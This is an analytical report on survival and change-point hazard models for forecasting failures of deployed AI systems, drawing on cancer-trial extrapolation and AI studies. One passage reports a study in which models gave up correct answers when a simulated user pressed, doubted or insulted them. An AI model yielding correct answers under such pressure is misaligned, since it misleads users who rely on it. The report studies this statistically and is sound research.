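Averaging over the nine dates makes the rate only slightly more uncertain. With the date fixed after week 6, the variance of the rate is 0.840. The average variance across the nine dates is lower, 0.707, because the earlier dates leave more weeks after the change for estimating the rate. Differences between the rates estimated for each date add 0.175, bringing the total to 0.882. The standard deviation therefore rises from 0.92 to 0.94, and including the no-change model lowers it to 0.89. The number of failures also varies by chance around any given rate. With that variation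 included, the ten-week total has a standard deviation of about 11 in all three cases.

The prior on the rates affects the forecast as much as the averaging does. The Gamma(3,1) prior, which has a higher mean, gives a higher forecast at every step after the first.

| Basis of the forecast | Gamma(1,1) prior | Gamma(3,1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate after week 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Posterior mean, change fixed after week 6 | 42 | 46 |
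| Averaged over the nine dates | 38 | 43 |
| No-change model included at equal prior odds | 34 | 40 |

### Three shapes for the new regime

All these forecasts assume a constant rate after the change and no further shifts during the next ten weeks. *Extending Beyond Bagust and Beale* also assumes a constant rate for long-term survival. For the retailer, this assumption would describe a lasting regression, such as an unreversed model update that made the assistant worse at reading refund conditions.

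A Weibull rate keeps rising or falling after the change. A rising rate would describe progressive decay, which might happen if the refund policy kept changing while the documents the assistant consults stayed the same. A falling rate might mean that customers are learning to avoid the questions the assistant gets wrong.

The rate can also return gradually to its old level. Cooney and White model this through the hazard ratio:

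HR(t) = 1 − (1 − HR_initial) exp(−ω(t − τ)).

Here τ is the time when the return begins, HR_initial is the hazard ratio up to then, and ω is the speed of the return. They designed the formula for drugs whose benefit fades, so that a ratio below 1 climbs towards 1. It works equally well for a ratio above 1. An operator without a comparison group would use the rate before the shift as the baseline, and the ratio would fall towards 1 as staff corrected one outdated document after another. The excess over the baseline halves every 0.69/ω weeks. If the baseline rate is a constant θ₀, the expected number of failures between τ and t is

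θ₀[(t − τ) + (HR_initial − 1)(1 − exp(−ω(t − τ)))/ω].

Suppose the retailer starts repairs at the end of week 10 and removes half of the remaining excess every four weeks, so ω is 0.173. The raw baseline is 1.83 failures a week and the initial ratio is 5/1.83 = 2.73. The formula gives 33 failures over the next ten weeks. The extra failures total at most about 18, however long the assistant runs, whereas a lasting regression would add 32 every ten weeks.

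| Rate after the change | Possible meaning | Failures in the next ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5 a week | Lasting regression | 50 |
| Weibull with shape 2 (rising) | Progressive decay | 94 |
| Weibull with shape 0.5 (falling) | Problem easing by itself | 37 |
| Excess halves every four weeks from week 10 | Gradual repair | 33 |

Every row matches the 20 failures in weeks 7 to 10. The first three are hard to distinguish using this record, because the four weekly counts (5, 4, 6 and 5) are only about 1.1 times as probable under the constant rate as under either Weibull rate. The Weibull rows measure time from the start of the record. If time restarted at the change, a shape of 2 would imply 225 failures, but the counts would then be about 50 times less probable than under a constant rate.

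Clinical trials present the same difficulty. In the vemurafenib trial, Cooney and White's constant and Weibull versions fitted almost equally well but gave different estimates of the drug's effect on restricted mean survival time, the average survival time up to a stated horizon. Over 50 months, the drug added 2.56 months under the constant hazard and 1.94 under the Weibull, whose rising hazard brought the two survival curves together sooner. *Time series methods for extrapolating survival data in health technology assessment* (Kearns, 2020) cites a more extreme case from another cancer treatment, in which two of the fifteen methods compared fitted the observed data almost identically but estimated survival benefits of 13.9 and 80.4 months.

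The choice of shape matters more the further ahead the forecast runs. The retailer wants a forecast only as long as its record, but some forecasts run much longer than their data. In 28 appraisals of cancer treatments by England's health technology assessors in 2017, the forecasts averaged 31.4 years and the longest available follow-up averaged 3.1 years, according to a review that Kearns cites.

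### Does only the last segment count?

Critics commonly object that piecewise models discard most of the data when they forecast. Kearns points out that the last segment often contains a small fraction of the sample, which makes its failure rate uncertain, and that its starting point is essentially arbitrary when an analyst chooses it by hand. But he also criticizes models that fit one curve to the whole record, because they give most weight to the early period, when the most units are under observation, although the latest failures are probably more informative about the future.

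Cooney and White accept that the objection generally applies to change-point models, but reply that it doesn't have to. The gradual-return model uses the hazard ratio from before the change-point. An analyst can also estimate the baseline hazard from the whole record and let only the treatment effect change, or use a prior that centres each segment's hazard ratio on the previous one. In the vemurafenib trial, they estimated the final hazard from patients on the drug after the change-point and from the entire comparison group. An operator could do something similar if some customers never received an update.

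Estimating the date of the shift also answers part of the objection, because the analyst no longer picks where the last segment starts and the early weeks help determine it. In the retailer's forecast, the no-change model also uses all ten weeks and has 46% of the weight. Kearns's solution is a dynamic survival model, which lets the rate drift from one interval to the next and uses all the data but gives recent data more weight. In his simulations, it often forecast better than current practice but risked doing worse when the sample was small or the follow-up was short, as both are for the retailer.

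### Are sudden jumps plausible?

Cooney and White also answer the other objection, that a hazard that jumps is unrealistic because diseases do not change course overnight. Their models can keep the baseline hazard continuous and change only the hazard ratio. They also think continuity is not strictly necessary, because nobody observes a hazard directly and they have often seen real survival curves drop steeply. In the interferon trials, models with a gradual and an abrupt loss of benefit fitted about equally well, scoring 2009.2 and 2009.4 respectively (lower is better).

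Assuming a sudden jump in the failure rate is easier to justify for software, at least when every customer gets an update at once. If the supplier releases the update over three weeks instead, the failure rate rises in stages. A model with a single jump may then place the change partway through the rise and include some weeks with lower failure rates in the last segment, which makes the forecast too low.

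A smooth curve avoids the jump. *survextrap* (Jackson, 2023) builds the hazard from overlapping smooth pieces called M-splines, which join at times called knots. *Simulation-based assessment of a Bayesian M-spline survival model* (Timmins, 2026) fitted such curves to 1,000 simulated trials with five years of follow-up. The average estimate of mean survival over those five years matched the true value of 3.19 years, and 94.5% of the 95% credible intervals contained that value. The study did not test forecasts beyond the follow-up, where the smooth model has the same limitation as a piecewise one because its hazard is constant after the last knot.

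### Bringing in outside knowledge

If the record cannot determine the tail, the part of the curve beyond the data, the analyst has to use outside evidence or accept a very wide range of forecasts. *A systematic review of methods to incorporate external evidence* (Bullement, 2023) found many ways to add such evidence but no study that compared how accurately the methods predicted survival.

Jackson's method turns an expert's judgement into imaginary data. If the expert's belief about a survival probability follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, the model treats it as *a* survivors out of *a* + *b* units. Suppose an engineer thinks an installation running at week 20 has about an 80% chance of still running at week 30, and Beta(16, 4) describes this belief. The model then adds 20 imaginary installations, 16 of which survive the ten weeks.

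A Gamma prior can be used in the same way for the retailer's repeated failures. Suppose an engineer expects the rate to settle at 2 a week and is as confident as if she had seen 12 weeks of data. With the change fixed after week 6, the posterior mean becomes (20 + 24)/(4 + 12) = 2.75 a week, and the forecast is about 28 failures instead of 42. Her prior has three times the weight of the four weeks of real data, so she should have good grounds for it, such as records of how earlier regressions ended.

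Experts can also constrain the timing. Cooney and White suggest asking them when two hazards are most likely to have become equal and building the answer into the analysis. Jackson lets the analyst set the dates when an effect starts to fade and when it is gone. Between those dates, the logarithm of the hazard ratio moves in a straight line to zero, so the ratio ends at 1. That would suit a retailer whose supplier has promised a complete fix by a given date.

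Real data from elsewhere can serve the same purpose. Cooney's package adds the general population's death rates to the last estimated hazard, so the projected risk rises as patients age. An operator could likewise add a known rate of network outages. *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* (Timmins, Torabi and colleagues, 2025) added simulated long-term records to five-year trials. Even when the hazard in those records was 20% too high or too low, the forecasts were better than with no outside data. For the retailer, the closest equivalent would be failure logs from other companies using the same model, provided those companies define a bad answer the same way.

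A constant tail adds no uncertainty after the record ends, even though the rate may well change later. *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo* (Hardcastle, Livingstone and Baio, 2025) instead lets the logarithm of the hazard wander at random, with a pull towards values the analyst considers plausible. The pull has little effect where data are plentiful and the most influence where they run out. For 191 colon cancer patients followed for up to three years, different versions of the model gave almost the same mean survival within those three years, about 2.2 years. Over the full horizon, estimated mean survival was 5.4 years with a constant tail, 4.7 with random wandering and no pull, and 3.8 with a pull towards a typical hazard.

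The paper states that the constant tail gave narrower intervals, but its own interval for mean survival was slightly wider with the constant tail (4.1 to 7.3 years) than with random wandering (3.1 to 6.1 years).

The less data a record contains, the more the projection depends on outside information. Hardcastle and colleagues also analysed a leukaemia trial of 810 patients in which only 11.5% died. Their estimate of mean survival in the comparison group ranged from 4.3 to 10.8 years, depending on the prior for the tail. Projections for an AI system that rarely fails depend on the prior in the same way.

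## How accurate have these projections been in medicine?

Health agencies judge a drug by how much life it adds on average over a lifetime, but cancer trials often end while many patients are still alive, so much of that average has to be forecast. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) gives the example of pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy, for cancer of the oesophagus. The appraisal committee at NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, found four ways of forecasting survival credible. Across the four, the estimated benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) per patient, and each such year cost twice as much under the least optimistic forecast as under the most optimistic.

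Agencies could check a forecast against later data from the same trial, but they seldom do. According to Latimer and Adler, NICE rigorously reappraises treatments in its Cancer Drugs Fund but rarely carries out its other reviews comprehensively. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from simulations and a few trials with longer follow-up. AI operators could build a better record much faster, since they can compare a ten-week forecast with the outcome ten weeks later.

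### From a date picked by eye to an estimated one

Bagust and Beale (2014), in *Survival Analysis and Extrapolation Modeling of Time-to-Event Clinical Trial Data*, argued that standard survival curves can produce biased forecasts and that analysts should put the trial data first. Their method uses the observed Kaplan–Meier curve up to a hand-picked time and assumes a constant hazard after it. A plot of the cumulative hazard can help analysts choose that time, because a constant hazard appears as a straight line.

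The weak point of these projections is the hand-picked time at which the model changes. *Adoption of Piecewise Modelling* (Liu and Griffiths, 2022) reviewed the 20 most recent cancer submissions to NICE as of December 2021 and found that eight used some kind of piecewise model for their main forecast. The independent reviewers accepted seven of the eight. Their most common concern was the time at which the observed curve stopped and the projection began. Estimating that time from the data makes the choice less arbitrary but doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

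### Forecasts checked against later data

Of the 59 appraisals reviewed in *Extending Beyond Bagust and Beale*, six had considered the hand-picked method. Cooney and White found later survival data for three of those six. In two of the three, the change-point model's prediction was closer than those of standard survival curves adjusted for the death rate of the general population. Three cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the closest forecast may still be inaccurate. The sample probably also favoured the model, because someone involved in each appraisal had already thought a constant long-term hazard worth considering.

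Two case studies from the consultancy Costello Medical were less favourable. Both fitted models to an early release of data from trials of pembrolizumab in lung cancer, then compared the projected average survival with a later release.

Davies (2024), in *A Case Study Using Keynote-010 to Compare and Evaluate Long-Term Survival Estimates*, tested Cooney and White's method. The model, fitted to 31 months of data, estimated a change-point at 13 months. Davies compared it with hybrid models that use the observed curve up to a cut-point and a standard curve after it. Davies and Liu (2023), in *A Case Study Using Keynote-024 to Examine the Impact of Cut-Point Selection*, tested only hybrids with hand-picked cut-points, using 25 months of data.

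| Trial and horizon | Model | Projected average survival | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEYNOTE-010, 67.4 months | Change-point model, change at 13 months | 21.6 months | 22.5 months |
| | Hybrids cut at 5 months (average) | 22.3 months | |
| | Hybrids cut at 13 months (average) | 22.4 months | |
| KEYNOTE-024, 59.9 months | Six standard curves (average) | 2.70 years | 2.71 years |
| | Hybrids cut at 3 months (average) | 2.72 years | |
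| | Hybrids cut at 8 months (average) | 2.68 years | |
| | Hybrids cut at 14 months (average) | 2.82 years | |

In KEYNOTE-010, the change-point model ranked seventh of 13. Its estimate of average survival over 67 months was 4% too low, but this understates its forecasting error, because the 67 months include the 31 months of data used to fit the model. If the model fitted those months well, nearly all of the error came from the months it had to forecast. The timing of the change-point was probably not the cause, since hybrid models cut at the same 13 months came within 0.1 months of the observed value on average. Davies suggests that the assumption of constant hazards may have limited the model's accuracy.

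In KEYNOTE-024, the piecewise models did no better on average than the standard curves. The latest cut-point gave the worst forecasts, which Davies and Liu attribute to the small number of patients left for fitting the tail. Because a forecast that is too high can cancel one that is too low, the averages in the table make both kinds of model look more accurate than they would be for an agency relying on a single forecast.

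### When the method wins and loses in simulations

Simulations can test a method on far more cases, because the analyst knows the true answer. In the preprint *Extrapolation of Relative Treatment Effects using Change-point Survival Models*, Cooney and White simulated trials with 100, 300 or 500 patients in each arm, followed for three or five years. The hazards were Weibull, with a change-point at one or two years. In some trials the benefit of treatment began at the change-point, in others it ended there, and in others it faded from then on. While the treatment was working, the hazard ratio was 0.25 (a very strong benefit), 0.5 or 0.75.

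Each model projected how much longer treated patients would live on average over 15 years. The error is the distance between that figure and the true value, averaged over the simulated trials.

The change-point model did well with plenty of data and a strong effect, but it was less accurate than two alternatives with less data and a weaker effect. In trials with 500 patients per arm, five years of follow-up, a delayed benefit, a hazard ratio of 0.25 and a hazard that rose with time (a shape of 1.3), its error was 0.05 years. The error was 0.06 years for a gamma model, one of the standard curves, and 0.19 for a flexible spline, a smooth curve whose treatment effect can vary over time. In trials with 100 patients per arm, three years of follow-up, a hazard ratio of 0.75 and a falling hazard (a shape of 0.75), the change-point model's error was 0.82 years, compared with 0.66 for the spline and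 0.56 for the gamma model.

In Cooney and White's tables, the change-point model does not have the lowest error in every scenario, although they write that it does. Each table compares the model with two others in 36 settings, and the counts are as follows.

| What happened to the benefit | Change-point model best | Tied for best | Another model best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began late | 11 | 5 | 20 |
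| Ended early | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Faded gradually | 29 | 6 | 1 |

The size of the effect explains much of the pattern. When the benefit began late or ended early, the change-point model was more accurate than every other model in 14 of 24 settings with a hazard ratio of 0.25, in 11 of 24 with 0.5, and in one of 24 with 0.75. That last result is doubtful because the table gives an error of 0.22 years with 100 patients and 0.54 with 300, although more data should reduce the error. The error also rises with more patients in three other rows, which suggests misprints.

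The change-point model did worse in these cases even though the simulated data contained a change-point and the competing models had the wrong form. It has more quantities to estimate, and with a small sample or a weak effect, errors in those estimates can outweigh the advantage of having the right form. When the benefit faded gradually, the change-point model usually did better, but often by a small margin, and its estimates of the individual parameters were imprecise.

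The preprint also describes its simulations inconsistently. It reports 50 simulated datasets per setting in one sentence and 100 in the next. The Weibull shapes are 0.7 and 1.2 in the text but 0.75 and 1.3 in the tables. Neither discrepancy changes the broad pattern, but small differences in the results deserve little weight. With 50 datasets, the gap between 0.05 and 0.06 years could easily be due to chance.

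### A good fit does not settle the forecast

Analysts often choose a model by how well it fits the data they have, but this can lead to very inaccurate projections, as the vemurafenib trial, BRIM-3, shows. Cooney and White fitted their two change-point models and nine others to compare the drug with the chemotherapy dacarbazine. The table shows five of the eleven, best fit first, with the gain in average survival each projected over 50 months.

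| Model | Fit score (lower is better) | Projected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible spline with a varying treatment effect | 2300.2 | −0.51 months |
| Change-point, constant hazards | 2306.9 | 2.56 months |
| Change-point, Weibull hazards | 2308.6 | 1.94 months |
| Log-normal curve | 2312.8 | 6.73 months |
| Weibull curve without a change-point | 2330.4 | 4.54 months |

The spline fitted best but projected that vemurafenib would shorten lives, which Cooney and White call clearly implausible.

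The trial's final results allow a rough check. Chapman, Robert and colleagues (2017), in *Vemurafenib in patients with BRAFV600 mutation-positive metastatic melanoma*, report survival at yearly intervals:

| Years after entry | Vemurafenib | Dacarbazine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| 4 | 17.0% | 15.6% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives a gain of about 2.2 months over 50 months. The true figure is probably higher, because yearly points miss any wider gap in the first months, when the drug seemed to work best (the hazard ratio was 0.37 at the first analysis and 0.81 at the end). This estimate is therefore too rough to show whether 1.94 or 2.56 months is more accurate. But the log-normal curve's 6.73 months looks too high, because it would require an average gap of more than 40 percentage points over the first year.

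It is unclear how far this supports the change-point models. The preprint does not state which release of the trial data it used, so some of the 50 months may have been observed rather than forecast. The trial also did not fully meet the models' assumptions. Chapman and colleagues report that 84 of the 338 dacarbazine patients switched to vemurafenib, and that about half the patients in each group went on to other cancer treatments. These changes in treatment probably explain why the survival curves converged after about three years, so the convergence is weak evidence that the drug itself had stopped working.

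The results were similar for the two interferon trials, E1684 and E1690. The preprint describes the patients as having multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but these appear to be melanoma trials. Cooney and White estimated that the drug's benefit ended at about 1.19 years (0.73 to 1.90), then projected its effect on average survival in three ways. The gain was 0.46 years when they estimated the later hazard ratio from the data, 0.67 when they set it to 1, and 0.75 when they let it return gradually to 1. A flexible spline again fitted best, but it projected that 27% of untreated patients would be alive after 30 years, compared with only 19% of treated patients.

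Cooney and White reject that last projection as implausible, and they are probably right. But nobody has compared it with 30-year data, which would be a stronger test than plausibility. Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020) warn in *Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis*, a guide commissioned by NICE, that judging a forecast's plausibility after seeing it is subjective and open to personal bias.

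A plausible forecast can still fail if the hazard changes after the data end. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2021) tested five classes of model, none of them a change-point model, on a trial of the prostate cancer drug abiraterone with 1,183 patients. The study fitted the models to an early data release, with a median follow-up of 12.8 months, and compared their forecasts with a later release, with a median follow-up of 36.2 months. The forecasts largely agreed with one another, but all were poor. In the placebo group, the hazard rose in the early data and began to fall almost as soon as those data ended. In the abiraterone group, it kept rising until about two and a half years, then fell.

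A change-point model would have had the same problem, because it can only date changes that already show up in the data. Agreement between several models doesn't rule out this error either if they all extrapolate the same trend.

Kearns and colleagues also ran simulations in which the hazard changed direction twice and then rose in the long run. Standard curves missed both turns and generally fitted worst. With short or medium follow-up, they still often gave some of the best forecasts. This was luck, because the hazards they wrongly projected to fall happened to be close to the true ones, so a single successful forecast can come from a bad model.

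### When the benefit fades gradually

Many forecasts assume that a drug's benefit wears off after the trial, especially if patients stop taking it. NICE submissions often use a rule to build in this assumption. According to *A Spline‐Based Approach to Smoothly Constrain Hazard Ratios*, analysts may set the hazard ratio to 1 from a given date, or reduce the benefit in steps, for example to half for two years, then to a quarter for two more.

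Zhu, Hemstock and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Survival Extrapolation with Blended Hazards*, tested a smoother alternative on NICE's appraisal of pembrolizumab for melanoma. They fitted a curve to each arm of the trial, which then had a median follow-up of under 14 months, and another to outside data on patients given the comparison drug, ipilimumab, and followed for seven years. Each arm's forecast shifts gradually from its trial curve to the outside curve over a chosen period (months 24 to 60 in the main version), so the two arms' hazards become equal.

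That version projected that pembrolizumab would add 0.76 years to average survival over seven years. The trial's later data showed 0.77. The piecewise model in the original appraisal had projected 0.41. That model used the trial data for the first 12 months and then the same outside data for both drugs, which in effect ended pembrolizumab's extra benefit at one year.

The result is a reason for caution about fixing a change-point by hand, but it isn't a test of a model that estimates one. It also comes from a single trial, and the seven-year results were already available when Zhu and colleagues made their choices. They tried 16 combinations of the four settings that the analyst must choose, and the projected gain ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 years. Every combination was more accurate than the original forecast, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice among them, although the near-perfect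 match might.

The assumption that the hazards eventually become equal is questionable. In the seven-year data, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio did not always include 1 after month 60. *Can we detect treatment effect waning from time-to-event data?* (2025) objects more fundamentally that forcing two hazards to be equal cannot be interpreted as a fading effect, because the hazard ratio is not a causal comparison. A drug that keeps frail patients alive leaves more of them in the treated group, while similar patients in the other group have already died. The two death rates can then converge even though the drug still helps everyone who takes it.

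Some treatment benefits also grow over time. *Meta-analysis and network meta-analysis of time-to-event outcomes with non-proportional hazards* (2026) describes a model in which the hazard ratio changes steadily over time, and cites nivolumab combined with ipilimumab as a case where the ratio falls. For that treatment, a forecast that assumed a fading benefit would get the direction wrong.

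## What has survival analysis shown about AI failures so far?

Most survival analyses of AI systems use tests that last minutes or hours. They measure time by task length, or by the turns and steps of a single episode. Only the data on self-driving cars cover months of operation, which is the timescale the retailer needs to forecast.

### Task length

Ord's constant-hazard account rests on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR ran agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and recorded how long people needed for each one. If an agent fails at the same rate θ in every human-minute of work, it completes a task of length t with probability exp(−θt). The task length it completes with probability p is therefore −ln(p)/θ. The rate cancels when one such length is divided by another, so for success rates of 80% and 50%

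T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322.

If an agent's failure rate is constant over a task, an agent that gets through one stretch of work 80% of the time gets through three in a row 0.8³ = 51% of the time. The task length it can complete 80% of the time should therefore be about a third of the length it can complete 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He did not test the fit formally.

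People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord noted that this could reflect better error correction, or simply a mixture of people with different abilities.

Ord revised his view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data fitted Weibull curves and found a shape below 1, meaning a falling hazard, for every model. The shapes clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, rather than as time during which the agent might fail. In the simplest version, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of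 length h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t).

These curves meet at a 50% success rate but diverge at the high success rates most operators need. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, they imply the following.

| Curve | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull with shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
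| Difficulty rating | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |

The difficulty rating matches the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet best, but this is weak evidence for the rating, because the same curve arises if each task has a constant hazard and the hazards are exponentially distributed across tasks. Ord concluded that the 99% lengths are deeply uncertain.

### Does the hazard rise or fall within a task?

Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task because success curves cannot separate a falling hazard from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose a task of length t has cumulative hazard Z(t/s)^k, where Z is the task's difficulty, s sets the time scale and k is the Weibull shape within the task. Two independent attempts both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the probability of one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. An agent that completes half of all one-hour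 tasks should therefore succeed in both attempts at half of the 30-minute tasks if its hazard is constant (k = 1). It should do so at 19 minutes if the hazard falls with k = 0.6, and at 42 minutes if it rises with k = 2.

This method gave no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses of METR's data, and it often indicated a rising hazard for the strongest models. In the older of two data releases, the 95% interval indicated a rising hazard for all five of these models. In the newer release, it did so for nine of ten. However, it did so for only three of five when Zhao compared runs from separate batches, and for none of ten when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed and excluded those whose length it had estimated.

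Even the positive results assume that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, and that assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments. In the first, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps of a calculation right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had only those steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the shared steps fell by 31 percentage points. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If early steps are also harder in METR's longer tasks, the method will show a rising hazard where none exists.

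Recording errors step by step avoids this problem. In the first experiment, success over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been as safe as the first. The hazard did rise in the second half, at least for some of the problems. In a later experiment, Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and posed the second half as a new task. The error rate fell back to about that of a short task. An operator who can verify intermediate results might get the same benefit by splitting long jobs.

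Studies that use less controlled tasks are harder to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and reports that, for most of them, success on medium-length tasks was lower than a constant failure rate per step would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant rate predicts 0.758⁴ = 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The average over all ten models, however, fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts. It went from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, compared with a prediction of about 34%, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between the models. The average then rose to 52.1% on very long tasks. A survival curve cannot rise, so the long and very long tasks must have differed in more than length.

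The same paper found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. The paper attributes the difference to errors that persist from step to step, but it could equally arise because the start of a very long task is harder, as in Zhao's experiments.

Persistent errors can make the hazard rise even if nothing about the agent changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a model in which an agent enters an error state on 3% of steps, and each further step in that state has a 5% chance of ending the run. The hazard starts at zero and rises towards 3% a step as more of the surviving runs carry an error. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of noticing and correcting the error, the hazard levels off below 0.5% and about 60% survive. An analyst who fitted a change-point model to such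 runs could easily find a change-point in the early steps, even though the agent's rules never changed.

### Conversation turns and agent steps

Li and colleagues began with 700 questions in 39 subjects and nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simulated user challenged the models' correct answers in up to eight ways, such as asking whether the model was sure, claiming expertise or insulting it. The data contain 36,951 turns. The models are old, so the absolute survival times are a poor guide to current systems.

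Median survival was about 4.2 rounds in high-risk conversations and at least 7.8 in low-risk ones. The hazard ratio between the groups ranged from 1.87 to 2.67, depending on the statistical model.

The paper defines high risk as the top quarter of cumulative drift, which is the total change in meaning between successive user prompts. This drift is measured in the same conversations whose survival it is supposed to explain, so a conversation that fails in round 2 has had one opportunity to accumulate drift, while one that lasts to round 8 has had seven. Sorting by the final total would therefore tend to put the survivors in the high-drift group, the reverse of the reported result. Cumulative drift is also protective in the paper's regressions. The reported medians differ slightly between statistical models, so the groups may instead come from each model's predicted risk. Either way, the comparison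 does not show that an operator could sort conversations into these groups before they begin.

Sudden changes between prompts, or abrupt drift, had the opposite association. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio for abrupt drift was about 4.7, though the effect changed over the conversation, so a single ratio summarises it poorly. The follow-up prompts came from eight fixed templates, so a large jump in meaning may partly indicate which kind of pressure came next. If so, the pressure rather than the jump could be causing the failure.

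Li and colleagues also turned one model into a warning system that estimates the chance of failure in the next two turns. It gave a warning before 76% of failures, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 32%. This test covered only 140 conversations, although the stated test set was a fifth of the data, which should be more than 900.

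The agents in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* faced a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward and stop, or hold out for a larger one. The study covers eight models and 84,540 runs. Its hazard model is

log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = αₜ + Xβ,

where h(t) is the chance of claiming at step t after waiting until then, αₜ is a separate baseline for each step, and X describes the experimental conditions. The baseline can jump at every step, so the model does not estimate which jumps are real, as a change-point model would.

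About 82% of runs were censored at step 20 because the agent had not yet claimed. Instructing an agent to play a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of claiming at each step by 8.65. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B. The pooled data show a spike at the first step followed by low risk, but part of that decline occurs because models that tend to claim early drop out first.

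The paper's timing figures are inconsistent. It reports a median of 17 steps among runs that ended in a claim and an average of 16.5 steps over all runs. But the runs that lasted 20 steps are enough on their own to produce that average, so late claims would have pushed it higher. The rules also allow claiming the reward, so these hazards measure persistence under an instruction more than error.

### Months on the road

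Self-driving cars provide the closest precedent for the retailer's problem. Hong and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (cases where the safety driver took over from the software) among 482 cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The analysis starts in December 2017 because earlier public reports gave only monthly totals.

Hong and colleagues' model measures time by calendar date and exposure by miles driven, and it assumes that all of a company's cars have the same rate per thousand miles on any given day. They fitted that rate with three smooth curves from software reliability and with a more flexible spline. Pan and colleagues later fitted a simpler trend to monthly totals from the same records. The table gives the start and end rates from the first analysis and the monthly trends from the second.

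| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Rate per thousand miles at start | Rate at end | Monthly trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | About 0.1 | About 0.05 | −2%, compatible with zero |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | About 0.2 | About 0.05 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | About 10 | About 0.1 | −14% |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 | +1%, compatible with zero |

Cruise's improvement appears in both analyses, but Waymo's is less certain. The margin of error on Pan and colleagues' estimate for Waymo runs from a fall of about 70% over the two years to a rise of nearly 30%. Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is exaggerated, because every disengagement in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. A change-point model might well have put a sharp drop near day 200, and analysts might have attributed it to better software when it was partly due to a change in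 which cars were driving.

The failure rates may not have changed smoothly. The spline's AIC was lower than the best smooth curve's by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI. Hong and colleagues found almost no sign that some cars were more failure-prone than others, yet Pan and colleagues found two to three times the expected variation between months at the same two companies. Abrupt shifts in the rate could produce both results, but so could bursts of related failures, and neither team fitted a change-point model.

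Neither study made a forecast, but the published estimates show how much one would depend on the choice of curve. The best smooth curve for Waymo puts the rate at 0.056 per thousand miles when the record ends. Carried forward two years, it falls to about 0.011, a drop of 80%. Over the same period, Pan and colleagues' trend would give a drop of about 40%, and a constant rate would give no drop. The first curve falls so steeply because it assumes that the total number of failures is finite, as if engineers were working through a fixed stock of bugs, which is doubtful for a system that receives new software. Hong and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper by Merkel that used aggregated counts from 2015 to 2017. According to its title, such curves predict disengagements.

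Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failure because, as Pan and colleagues point out, they don't capture dangerous driving when nobody takes over. The records also lack the speed and surroundings at the time, so a company could appear to improve by choosing easier roads.

Later work examines how one error causes another. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) presents a model that separates original errors in a self-driving system from those they trigger, and predicts errors more accurately than standard reliability models. The data come from a simulator in which the researchers injected the errors themselves.

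### Has anyone applied the full method to a deployed AI system?

No known study fits a change-point hazard model to the failures of a deployed AI system and projects the failure rate after the change point forward.

Engineers already use change-points in reliability-growth models, which track how a product's failure rate changes as they find and fix its faults. The statistics package JMP includes a model that fits a Weibull-type failure rate to repeated failures and searches for a single date when the pattern changes. In JMP's example, which uses data on brakes, the estimated date is 21 December 2011. The software then calculates confidence intervals as if that date were known.

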